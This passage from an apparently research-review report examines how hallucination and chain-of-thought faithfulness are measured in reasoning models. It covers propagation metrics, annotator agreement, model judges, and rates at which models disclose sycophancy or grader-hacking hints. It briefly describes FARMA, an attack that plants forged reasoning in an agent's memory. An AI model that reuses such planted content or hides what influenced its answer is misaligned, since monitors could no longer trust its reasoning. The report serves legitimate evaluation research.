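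More reasoning seldom helped. o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy barely changed. On SimpleQA, the hallucination ratio rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

To explain these changes, Zhao and colleagues took the questions that a model answered wrongly at only one level of effort and checked whether its response at the other level was a correct answer or a refusal. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini answered wrongly only at lower effort, it refused 93.1% at higher effort. The figure for the distilled model was 88.8%. Of the wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b gave only at higher effort, 95.0% were to questions it had declined at lower effort. Extra reasoning seems mainly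 to have changed the models' willingness to answer.

These percentages leave out the new attempts that succeeded. A model that attempts 100 questions it used to decline and gets 90 right also produces new wrong answers, nearly all of them on those questions. The better evidence against gpt-oss-20b is that its wrong answers rose by 25 points without a consistent gain in accuracy, so most of the extra attempts probably failed. The model would also switch between answering and refusing some questions in two runs at the same effort, and repeated runs at each level would show how many.

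Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from longer traces on this kind of question. Some facts, such as a particular person's birthday, can't be deduced from other facts. A longer trace only processes what the model's parameters already contain, so it can't add information about such a fact. This argument implies a limit on accuracy, but a model at low effort may not have reached it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, cites work in which extra computation improved one model's recall.

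Effort can have different effects when the prompt contains the information needed for the answer. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) asks models questions about worlds whose exact state a program tracks, including grids of rooms and records of work in a computer terminal. It counts every wrong response as a hallucination, so its hallucination rate is 100% minus accuracy. For some questions, the right response is that there isn't enough evidence to answer.

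| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.5, grid | Sonnet 4.6, grid | GPT-5.5, terminal | Sonnet 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 7.2% | 13.6% | 20.8% |
| Low | 5.0% | 8.1% | 5.1% | 19.7% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 17.8% |
| High | 4.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Highest | not given | 8.1% | 4.7% | 13.8% |

In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5's error rate stayed flat as reasoning effort increased, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly. Most of Sonnet's increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its error rate rose from 19.7% with no reasoning to 27.1% at the highest effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that simulating events several steps ahead gives a model more chances to invent an intermediate state. In the terminal tasks, the same change in effort reduced Sonnet's errors by about a third and GPT-5.5's by about two thirds.

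GPT-5.5 improved less on the terminal questions where it should have declined to give a definite answer. It handled 80.8% of them correctly with no reasoning, between 76.9% and 78.6% at three of the four reasoning levels, and 84.3% at high effort. This loosely resembles the SimpleQA results, in that more reasoning often made the model more likely to commit to an answer. Claims that reasoning effort raises or lowers "hallucination" therefore need to specify both the task and the denominator.

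### Counting false claims inside the trace

A wrong answer can follow from one false claim or several, so Lu and colleagues split DeepSeek-R1's traces on the internet-standards questions into individual claims, each a fact, a sub-conclusion or a logical step. A smaller language model, under human supervision, marked the false claims and used the whole trace to judge whether each was accepted, corrected or rejected. Suppose a trace about a triangle states that 25 + 144 = 159. The claim counts as accepted if the trace goes on to use 159, corrected if the trace later changes the sum to 169, and rejected if the trace abandons that line of reasoning.

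The table gives the average number per trace. Type I questions are sound questions that the model answered wrongly, and Type II questions contain three planted falsehoods. Control questions are sound questions that the model answered correctly.

| Average per trace | Control | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 (0.7%) | 6.73 (12.8%) | 7.01 (18.1%) |
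| **The model's own errors** | 0.73 | 6.73 | 5.25 |
| Accepted | 0.53 (74%) | 3.06 (46%) | 2.94 (56%) |
| Corrected | 0.12 (16%) | 2.80 (42%) | 1.80 (34%) |
| Rejected | 0.08 (11%) | 0.86 (13%) | 0.50 (10%) |
| **Planted falsehoods** | none | none | 2.95 |
| Accepted | | | 0.76 (26%) |
| Corrected | | | 0.85 (29%) |
| Rejected | | | 1.33 (45%) |

In the Type II column, the model corrected or rejected 74% of the planted falsehoods, but it also made about five errors of its own per trace and accepted more than half of them. Roughly four out of five accepted errors were therefore its own. Lu and colleagues think the model invents facts to support the question's premise, sometimes after noticing that the premise is wrong.

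The percentages can mislead without the counts. The model accepted 74% of the errors in the control traces, a worse rate than in either kind of hallucinated trace, but this amounts to about one accepted error per two traces. The percentages also appear to pool all traces, so longer traces count for more. Some of the counts are hard to reconcile. The control traces average 0.25 false claims but 0.73 errors by the model itself, and the two kinds of error in Type II add up to 8.20, more than the 7.01 false claims. Annotators presumably counted these in separate passes with slightly different units.

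Trace length also complicates comparisons. Lu and colleagues report that hallucinated traces contain about 2.12 times as many moments of reflection as control traces (9.33 versus 4.40 for Type I), but the hallucinated traces are also longer, and the ratio per claim is only about 1.5. Some of the remaining difference may come from the questions themselves, because the control questions ask "why" something is so, while the Type I questions ask for a date, an author or a number. Comparing traces only within the Type I template questions avoids this problem. Those traces averaged 26 claims when all five sampled answers to a question were right and 53 when all five were wrong, although difficulty could still explain both the length and the errors.

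The paper's headline "hallucination passage rates", 62.54% and 56.08%, are rates per question. They equal the shares of candidate questions that entered the Type I and Type II samples. A question entered if at least four of its five answers failed, so these rates are compatible with a trace in which more than 80% of the claims are true.

A false claim also doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant fact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, had a larger model find the step where an incorrect solution went wrong. If the step contained a factual error, the larger model turned the fact into a separate question, which the original model answered without seeing the trace. In two versions of Qwen3-4B, nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases involved a fact that the model got right when asked alone. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to the surrounding reasoning,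 but some could be chance errors. The natural control is to resample the step with the trace still in place and check whether the error disappears.

In a similar check, Lu and colleagues asked the model neutrally about 500 false statements from the same pool as the Type II falsehoods, and it judged only 13 (2.6%) correct. In the Type II traces, it accepted 26% of the planted falsehoods. The gap probably overstates the effect of the prompt, since a question became Type II only if the model usually failed to correct all the falsehoods in it, but not knowing that the statements were false can't be the main reason the model accepted them.

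### How far an inserted statement spreads

An accepted statement does more damage, or more good, if later reasoning depends on it. The propagation rate measures this. If the trace has $n$ claims, the edit is at claim $k$, and $b$ later claims build on it, Lu and colleagues' definition gives

$$\text{propagation rate} = \frac{b}{n} \;\le\; \frac{n-k}{n}$$

In a trace of 50 claims, an edit at claim 10 can therefore reach at most 80% and an edit at claim 40 at most 20%. As with trace change, the solution is to count only what follows the edit. Dividing by those claims, $b/(n-k)$, can reverse the comparison:

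| | Edit at claim 10 | Edit at claim 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims after the edit | 40 | 10 |
| Later claims that build on it | 16 | 8 |
| Share of the whole trace | 32% | 16% |
| Share of the claims after the edit | 40% | 80% |

The early edit spreads twice as far by the original definition, but the late edit has twice the influence on the text it could affect by the corrected one. The ceiling may therefore explain some of Lu and colleagues' finding that influence decays along the trace, though only a small part if their three insertion points were just a few claims apart.

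The corrected rate also has weaknesses. It is undefined for an edit at the end, and with one or two claims left it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The edit also partly determines the length of the continuation. A model that accepts a correction and finishes in five claims, all based on it, scores 100%, while one that bases ten claims on the same correction and then makes ten more to check something else scores 50%. Reporting $b$ and $n-k$ separately lets readers distinguish these cases.

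Lu and colleagues' rule allows counting either "assertions or tokens", and the choice can change the rate a great deal. Suppose ten assertions follow an edit and occupy 300 tokens. If two of them build on the edit and each is 75 tokens long, propagation is 20% by assertions and 50% by tokens. A token count also includes hesitations and restatements of the question, which assert nothing. Counting assertions is closer to what the measure is meant to capture, but the result depends on where the annotator divides the text, so a study needs to fix its unit before scoring and use it throughout.

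Dividing by total length causes a similar problem in Zhao and colleagues' analysis of traces. When gpt-oss-20b answered SimpleQA questions incorrectly, the wrong answer first appeared 17.2% of the way through the trace at high effort, compared with 45.7% at low effort. Zhao and colleagues describe this as appearing earlier and connect it with confirmation bias, in which the model settles on a guess and invents support for it. In their example, the model guesses that something happened "maybe in 2005" and later claims to be fairly sure of it. But this model's reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort. If a low-effort trace has 1,000 tokens and a high-effort trace has 8,000, the wrong answer first appears at about token 457 in the short trace and token 1,376 in the long one. The model therefore reaches the guess later at high effort and then spends far longer on it, which may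 still be confirmation bias.

Whatever the denominator, the numerator requires evidence that a later claim depends on the earlier one. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the task is to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The trace first gives the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1. It then gets the other three remainders wrong, multiplies all four and arrives at 27 instead of 3. The products depend on the first mistake, but the other three remainders don't, since each comes from a separate division. Counting every false claim after the first as propagation would treat these three new errors as consequences of the old one. It would also wrongly suggest that changing 29 to 1 is enough to repair the calculation, when three incorrect remainders would still be in the product.

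Repetition isn't enough either, because a trace may repeat a false claim in order to reject it, or repeat it several times without drawing any conclusion from it. The most direct test is to remove or change the inserted statement, resample the rest of the trace, and see which claims become less common. This also identifies claims the model would have written anyway.

### Persistence after a correction

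Persistence is the share of originally wrong cases in which the answer still contains a factual error after a correction, whereas propagation describes the trace. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a correction reversed the hallucination in 22.5% of cases. If these were the only cases with no remaining error, the persistence rate was 77.5%.

The rule counts any factual error, so longer answers have more chances to fail. DeepSeek-R1's original answers averaged 211 tokens for Type I questions and 417 for Type II, so the rule was probably stricter for Type II. Edited Type II cases still had the lower hallucination rate, which makes the difference between the types somewhat more convincing.

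A single persistence rate also combines several outcomes. The error that the researcher corrected may survive, another original error may survive, or the model may remove both and introduce a new one. Only the first clearly shows resistance to the correction. In the RFC 3866 example, the falsehood that the edit addressed disappeared, but the case still counted as persistent. Annotators who already check the answer for errors could record which outcome occurred with little extra work.

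The missing run without a correction matters here too, because a Type I question could qualify for the sample even if DeepSeek-R1 had answered it correctly in one of five attempts. On such questions, 20% of answers might be right without a correction, which is close to 22.5%. Most of the questions may have been harder than this, though.

Yu and colleagues point out that the 71.83% adoption rate and the 22.5% repair rate don't establish how often an adopted correction works. If both rates cover the same cases, the success rate of adopted corrections could be anywhere from 0% to about 31%. It would be 31% (22.5/71.83) if every repair followed an adoption, and 0% if every repair occurred among the 28.17% of cases without adoption. The upper end is much more plausible, but determining the actual rate would require a joint count of adoption and repair.

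### Open and silent recovery

The reverse experiment starts with a correct trace and inserts an error. A model recovers if it still reaches the right answer. In the triangle example, suppose the edited trace gives the hypotenuse as 14 cm:

- The model writes "Wait, √169 is 13" and answers 30. This is an open recovery.
- The model writes "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" and never mentions the 14. This is a silent recovery.
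- The model writes "5 + 12 + 14 = 31" and answers 31. It has not recovered.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), by Yee and colleagues, studied open and silent recoveries from errors separately. It found that models recovered more often when the error was obvious and when the context gave more evidence for the right answer. These conditions affected open and silent recoveries differently, which a single recovery rate would not show.

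Suppose a researcher corrupts 100 traces, and the model openly corrects 45, silently recovers from 15 and gets the other 40 wrong. The recovery rate is 60%. Silent recoveries are 15% of the corrupted traces but 25% of the recoveries, so "the silent recovery rate" is as ambiguous as "the hallucination rate". A monitor can use the 15% to judge how often a corrupted trace contains an uncorrected error that had no effect on the answer, while the 25% is how often the model recovers silently when it recovers at all.

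In a silent recovery, the model may have recomputed the value internally, recalled the answer, or copied the correct value from elsewhere in the trace. To separate these explanations, the researcher can check whether the model answers the question correctly without a reasoning trace, and whether the correct value appears anywhere before the edit. An open recovery can also look silent if the correction comes hundreds of tokens later, or if the provider shows only a summary that omits it.

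Measuring recovery requires a comparison with unedited continuations. If unedited continuations reach the right answer 90% of the time and corrupted ones 72%, the recovery rate is 72%, but the edit lowered accuracy by only 18 points. The baseline accuracy of unedited continuations is often below 100% even when every original answer was right, because a model that succeeded once may fail on another attempt.

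Recent studies differ in what they count as recovery. Xiong and colleagues' pass rates for thinking drafts can't be used as recovery rates, because a model also passes when it follows the misleading step to its implied conclusion. Lu and colleagues describe three responses to an inserted falsehood but don't report how often each occurs. Their counts of naturally occurring errors are closer to a recovery rate. DeepSeek-R1 corrected or rejected 54% of its own errors on Type I questions and 44% on Type II, but the answers were still wrong.

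A model can recover from most errors and still leave some uncorrected in a trace that contains many. If it corrected each error independently 54% of the time, it would correct every error in a trace with seven of them only about 1% of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, since real errors aren't independent and many don't affect the answer. But it shows why a recovery rate measured on traces with a single inserted error may greatly overestimate recovery in traces where the model has made several errors of its own.

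Falsehoods in the prompt can also fail to reach the answer. In *HIVE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task and a generated description of the input, which was either faithful or contained unsupported statements. On text-only tasks, the false description led to higher accuracy than the faithful one in 20 of 35 model-task pairings. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with the false description in seven of their ten pairings, by up to 13.8 points. The system that labelled the descriptions was about 82% accurate on a separate test, so mislabelled descriptions may have hidden some of the harm. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model noticed the falsehood or never used the description.

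### What intervention studies have established

Yu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on a broader worry, that making a model better at reasoning makes it less reliable about facts. They ask whether one specified intervention, with everything else held fixed, raises reasoning ability $R$ and lowers factual reliability $F$ by more than some minimum amounts chosen in advance:

$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

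For example, if both margins are 2 points, an intervention that raises a mathematics score by 6 points and lowers a factual score by 3 would qualify, provided the uncertainty in both changes is small enough.

They examined 58 sources for such a result, 34 from their collection of 312 and 24 from further searches, and found none. They still found none after dropping the requirements for preset margins and reported uncertainty. They say this leaves the trade-off unresolved and doesn't show that it is absent.

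The studies' weaknesses are mostly in their designs. Some compare models whose training data, rewards and methods all differ, so the results can't be attributed to any one of these. In one set of 12 paired systems, the four that combined training on worked examples with reinforcement learning improved on both factual tests, while the three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of them. Other studies find that traces containing a false fact are followed by worse answers, but the researchers observed those facts instead of inserting them, so a hard question could have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer. The RFC editing experiment did insert its statements, but it didn't measure reasoning ability. Zhao and colleagues' study of effort also lacks a separate measure of reasoning ability, so its rising hallucination ratios can't show a trade-off between hallucination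 and reasoning ability.

Intervention studies have found a gap between adopting a correction and recovering the right answer, and have shown directly that a model can reuse a planted error. In an attack called FARMA, forged reasoning enters an AI agent's stored memory and the agent later draws on it. This doesn't show how often ordinary errors spread in the same way. To find out, Yu and colleagues propose planting premises that are supported, unsupported or already refuted, varying whether the model gets an independent check, and measuring how often later reasoning uses each premise.

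## Who scores the cases, by what rules, and how well they agree

Measuring how often later reasoning uses a planted premise requires a judgment about each case. A program can compare numerical answers, but a person or another model has to judge whether the model being tested took up a correction, supported its answer or acknowledged a hint in its trace. Careful readers can judge the same trace differently, so the measured rate depends partly on who scored the traces and what instructions they had.

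### What the instructions have to settle

Suppose an annotator is scoring continuations of the triangle trace after an edit changed the hypotenuse from 13 to 14. If she knows the correct perimeter is 30, she will probably look harder for faults in a trace that ends in 31. To limit this bias, she could first read each continuation with its final answer hidden, and mark whether it adopts the edit and how it differs from the original. She would then see the final answer and mark whether the trace supports it. She would see the correct answer last, because only the persistence score needs it, and she shouldn't be able to change earlier marks.

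Ideally the scorer also wouldn't know which traces the researcher had edited. For trace change, the researcher can easily arrange this by mixing edited continuations with unedited reruns and showing her only the text after the edit. This is harder for adoption, because she has to know which statement to look for, but she can look for the same statement in the unedited reruns. If the model writes the corrected fact in 30% of those reruns, a 70% adoption rate overstates the edit's effect.

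The instructions also have to specify the unit to be scored (a trace, a step or a claim), and someone has to divide the text into those units before scoring begins. Otherwise, two annotators who split a paragraph differently will appear to disagree about its content.

An "uncertain" label lets annotators avoid guessing, but the reported rate then depends on whether uncertain cases are included in the total. Suppose annotators score 100 traces, mark 20 as uncertain and call 24 of the other 80 unfaithful. Dropping the uncertain cases gives a rate of 30%. The rate over all 100 could be from 24% to 44%, depending on how many of the uncertain traces are unfaithful. Uncertain traces are unlikely to be a random sample, so dropping them may bias the rate. Reporting the number of uncertain cases lets readers work out the range.

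Annotators will disagree on some cases, and a study can have them discuss these or keep their original scores. Discussion catches slips and misread rules, and it produces one label per case. But the more confident annotator may win the argument, and any agreement figure calculated afterwards is bound to be high. The original scores show how often two people reach the same label from the rules alone, but they include simple mistakes. A study can also keep both, calculating agreement from the original scores and rates from the settled ones. Lu and colleagues' two experts scored separately before discussing their disagreements, so their procedure would have allowed this.

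### Two protocols compared

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) labelled whole traces as faithful or unfaithful in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They put 378 questions on logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions to four models and collected over 1,000 usable traces. Two experts first labelled every trace independently, recording their confidence and, for each unfaithful trace, the reason and the steps responsible. They then discussed the cases they disagreed on or felt unsure about. In a final round, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they still couldn't settle.

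In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) labelled single steps from models that answered questions using supplied passages. They counted a step as faithful if the passages stated or entailed it, whether or not it reflected the model's own computation. In one trace, the answer depends on where a football club is based, and the model writes that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. This is true, but the step is labelled unfaithful because the passages don't mention it. These labels are closer to a measure of hallucination than to faithfulness as this report uses the term.

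| | FaithCoT-Bench | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "faithful" | The trace reflects how the model reached its answer | The supplied passages support the step |
| Unit | Whole trace | Single step |
| Sample | Over 1,000 traces | 437 traces, 2,044 steps |
| Annotators | Two | Four in two pairs, and a fifth for disputes |
| Labels | Faithful, unfaithful or uncertain | Faithful or unfaithful, with one of four error categories for each unfaithful step |
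| Ways to express doubt | The "uncertain" label and a confidence level | A five-point confidence rating, a flag for review, and an option to skip the trace |
| Correct answer | Not mentioned in the instruction sheet | Highlighted on screen |
| Disputes | Discussion, then cross-checking | The fifth annotator decides after talking to both |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the subject | 0.82 for the label, 0.75 for the error category |

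Kappa measures agreement and reaches 1 when two annotators never differ. FaithCoT-Bench's figures appear higher, but Shen and colleagues calculated them after the two expert annotators had discussed the cases and discarded those they couldn't settle. The experts also used the discussion round to refine their reasons for calling a trace unfaithful into eight subtypes, so they were writing some of the rules while resolving their disagreements. A figure from the first round would be better evidence of whether someone else could apply the rules.

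The GRACE figures seem to come from the labels that each pair gave independently. Pham and colleagues also made the task hard on purpose by drawing the test traces from those on which three models had disagreed when judging a much larger pool. A kappa of 0.82 on such cases is good, though it may be partly due to the definition, since checking a step against a passage is more concrete than working out what a model was really doing.

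Two annotators can agree on most steps and still label many traces differently. About 38% of the steps in the GRACE test set are unfaithful, and at that rate a kappa of 0.82 means that annotators agree on roughly 91% or 92% of steps. If disagreements fell at random, two annotators would agree on every step of a five-step trace only about 64% of the time. Disagreements probably cluster in difficult traces, which would raise this figure.

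The unit of labelling also determines how an error that the model repairs is scored. One question in GRACE gives the principle that selling something you know to be defective, while calling it sound, is fraud. The seller in the example knew very little about the bicycle he sold. The model's first step accepts that he committed fraud, and its second step points out that he didn't know about the defect. Pham and colleagues' annotators marked the first step unfaithful and the second faithful. Someone labelling the whole trace would have to choose a single label. The trace might well pass under Shen and colleagues' rules, because they object to unexplained reversals and this one is explained. Step labels show where the error occurred, but a count of unfaithful steps doesn't distinguish a repaired error from one that reached the answer.

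### Kappa when nearly every case gets the same label

Two annotators who both label most traces "changed" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random in the proportions they actually used, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and negative when it is worse.

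The correction behaves strangely when one label dominates. In the two invented sets below, the annotators score 120 traces and disagree on only four.

| | Both "changed" | Only the first says "changed" | Only the second says "changed" | Both "unchanged" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all changed | 116 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 96.7% | −0.02 |
| Half changed | 58 | 2 | 2 | 58 | 96.7% | 0.93 |

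In the upper row, each annotator says "changed" 118 times out of 120, or 98.33%. Chance agreement is therefore $0.9833^2 + 0.0167^2 = 0.9672$, slightly more than the 0.9667 they achieved, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9667 - 0.9672}{1 - 0.9672} \approx -0.02$$

The kappa result reflects a real gap in the data, so it would be wrong to quote only the 96.7%, although the result doesn't mean the annotators were guessing. They never agreed that a trace was unchanged, so we can't tell from these 120 cases whether they would recognise an unchanged trace. Trace change scores are especially prone to this problem because almost any regenerated text differs somewhere from the original.

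The four counts are the most useful thing to report, and they fit in one line. Agreement can also be calculated for each label separately. If $a$ is the number of cases that both annotators call "changed", $d$ the number that both call "unchanged", and $b$ and $c$ the two kinds of disagreement, then

$$\text{agreement on "changed"} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad \text{agreement on "unchanged"} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

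In the upper row these are 98.3% and 0%. Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed to be less sensitive to a dominant label. AC1 is 0.97 here, which is fairer to the annotators but obscures the lack of evidence about unchanged traces. A better remedy is to add unedited reruns and placebo edits to the sample, or to require a larger difference before a trace counts as changed, so that annotators have more opportunity to use both labels.

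### Whether readers can see unfaithfulness

High agreement shows that annotators apply a rule in the same way, but they could all be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue from principle that people can't judge faithfulness by reading, and Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They asked people which steps of a trace causally influence later steps, and took the correct answers from counterfactual measurements on the model. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where most participants agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time.

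Identifying which of four steps in a trace influenced a fifth is harder than labelling a trace unfaithful. A reader who can't identify that step may still notice that the reasoning supports one option but the final answer is another.

The labels in FaithCoT-Bench allow a less direct check. In their audit of the benchmark, Angdembay and colleagues found that a wrong answer alone predicted an "unfaithful" label (AUC 0.696) better than any score computed by formula. They also analyzed right and wrong answers separately to see whether the scores could do more than detect wrong answers. On traces with right answers, three of the formula-based scores had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67 after the researchers reversed those that predicted in the wrong direction. On the 270 traces with wrong answers, none of the scores was detectably better than guessing. The highest AUC was 0.541, with a confidence interval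 from 0.476 to 0.608, so a modest effect is still possible.

In the version of the data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, annotators had labelled 45% of wrong-answer traces unfaithful, but only 14% of right-answer traces. Models may rationalise more on questions they can't answer. Alternatively, the annotators may have judged traces more harshly when they knew or could guess that the answer was wrong, even though their instructions told them to disregard correctness. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the annotators could plausibly see whether an answer was correct. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the same traces to two groups of annotators and giving only one group the correct answers.

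The labels have also been less stable than a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 suggests. Shen and colleagues reported 185 unfaithful traces with right answers in their paper. The later release has 120 more labelled traces in total but only 107 of this kind, so at least 78 traces had changed label or dropped out. The share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers rose from 52% in the earlier release to 69% in the later one. For a time, the documentation gave the wrong meanings for the label codes, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the right-answer and wrong-answer groups.

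Shen and colleagues have a reasonable reply to this criticism. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so they look for faults that a reader can see, such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided treatment of the options. One of their traces correctly identifies Goetz as a New Yorker who became famous for a controversial act in the 1980s, but it relies on an invented story about someone being bitten on the subway. The annotators flagged it because it considers several candidates without giving a reason for choosing one, a fault a reader would want flagged regardless of the computation behind the trace.

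Other examples are less convincing. One trace explains that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, and correctly concludes that it didn't originally stand for anything. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without an explanation, but it is hard to find any reasoning that the conclusion overturns. Annotators following these rules also can't detect when a model recalls an answer from memory and writes flawless working to support it.

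Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect more than surface faults. Angdembay and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to recognise traces in which a hint had changed the answer but wasn't mentioned. On the benchmark's wrong-answer traces, the probe separated the human "faithful" and "unfaithful" labels with an average AUC of 0.616 across the model's layers. The surface text didn't seem to explain this, because a classifier trained on the text of the same hinted traces did no better than guessing. But the same test on Qwen-2.5-7B found no separation, with an average AUC of 0.484. It is reasonable to use the labels as a record of faults that readers noticed, but treating them as the truth about how a model reached its answer requires much more trust.

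### Models as judges

Reading thousands of traces is slow, so most large studies use another model as the judge. The best such judges agree with people fairly well. Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate every labelled trace without seeing the correct answer. Its ratings were the only signal that beat the wrong-answer baseline (AUC 0.782). Like the other signals, they did worse on wrong answers (0.679) than on right ones (0.830). In Shen and colleagues' own tests on logic and algebra questions, a judge that read the whole trace agreed with the human labels with a kappa between 0.30 and 0.67, depending on which model wrote the traces. Inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed gave kappas between 0.06 and 0.54.

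These comparisons favour the judges a little, because the evaluation prompt that Shen and colleagues publish gives the judge model much the same definitions of unfaithfulness as the annotators had, so it checks for the same visible faults. The judge's success is evidence that the rules can be automated, but little evidence that they pick out traces that misrepresent the computation of the model that produced them.

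A judge's accuracy also depends on details of the prompt that papers often leave out. Pham and colleagues score judges by F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful steps that the judge flags, on a scale up to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 81.5. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 when its prompt listed the possible error categories, and 68.8 when the prompt asked only whether each step was faithful. It scored 67.3 when the prompt listed the categories but presented the steps one at a time. Qwen3.5-27B also lost about six points without the categories, but it did slightly better with one step at a time, so no single format was best for both models.

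Using several judges reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. The three judges that Pham and colleagues used to sort their traces agreed unanimously on 79.2% of steps, and the researchers used high-agreement traces as training data without human labels. People then labelled only traces on which the judges had disagreed. Those traces make a demanding test, but they can't be used to measure how often all three judges are wrong together, which is a real possibility when two of them come from the same model family. The researchers could have estimated this by having people label a small random sample of the unanimous cases.

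### One set of traces, three disclosure rates

The rule a judge applies can matter more than its accuracy. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers over the 10,276 hint-influenced traces that the twelve models in *Lie to Me* had produced. The first searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second sends whatever the search misses to a panel of three models, which decide by majority vote. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether the trace treats the hint as a reason for the answer. The three classifiers gave disclosure rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, respectively. The figure for the text search is doubtful, because Young's own breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The other two are consistent with the breakdown. The rates from 39.7% to 89.9% given earlier for these models come from Sonnet, which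 was the strictest judge overall.

The gap between the second and third classifiers depends heavily on the hint:

| Hint | Search and panel | Sonnet | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader hacking | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

In many of the disputed traces, the model mentions the hint and then claims to have reached the answer independently. In Young's illustration, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and says it also arrives at B. The text search counts this as disclosure. Sonnet doesn't, because the model presents the professor's view as incidental. Both readings are defensible. The text search's reading suits someone monitoring the model, who would learn from the trace that a suggestion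 was present and could check for its influence. Sonnet's suits someone who wants an honest account of why the model chose B, since the model had picked a different answer before the professor's view was added to the prompt.

The panel and Sonnet disagree on sycophancy (kappa 0.06) almost entirely because Sonnet applies a stricter rule for what counts as disclosure. Both classifiers found disclosure in 1,095 of the 2,034 traces, and neither did in 54. The panel alone found it in 883 and Sonnet alone in 2, compared with about 30 for Sonnet alone if their verdicts were unrelated. Nearly every trace that passes Sonnet's rule therefore also passes the panel's looser one. The kappa is close to the highest value possible for two classifiers whose overall rates differ by 43 points.

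The metadata hint is the exception, since Sonnet alone found disclosure in 297 traces and the panel alone in 151. In Young's example, the model chooses D as most consistent with "the expected format", which Sonnet counted as a veiled reference to the metadata. The panel also received only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, so it may have missed some later references.

The choice of classifier also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest disclosure rate of the twelve models according to the search and panel, at 98.9%, but came seventh according to Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third under Sonnet. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Young recommends publishing the full prompt for any model judge and reporting the range from at least two classifiers. This seems right, and running Sonnet over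 the entire set cost only $48.99. But that range isn't a confidence interval. If both classifiers miss the same veiled references, the true rate can lie outside it, and Young had no human labels to check them against.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

With a sample of human labels, a researcher can estimate how often the judge errs and adjust the reported rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It needs two numbers from the sample. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of true disclosures that it recognises, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of non-disclosures that it correctly rejects. If the true disclosure rate is $\theta$, the judge will report disclosure in a share

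$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of traces. The first term is the disclosures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 traces in which a hint changed the answer and finds disclosure in 400. People label another 200 traces from the same model, and 100 turn out to disclose the hint while 100 don't. The judge recognises 90 of the disclosures, so $q_1 = 0.90$, and wrongly finds disclosure in 20 of the others, so $q_0 = 0.80$. The corrected rate is

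$$\frac{0.40 + 0.80 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.20}{0.70} \approx 28.6\%$$

If 286 of the 1,000 traces were true disclosures, the judge would correctly flag about 257 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 143 of the other 714, which gives the original total of 400.

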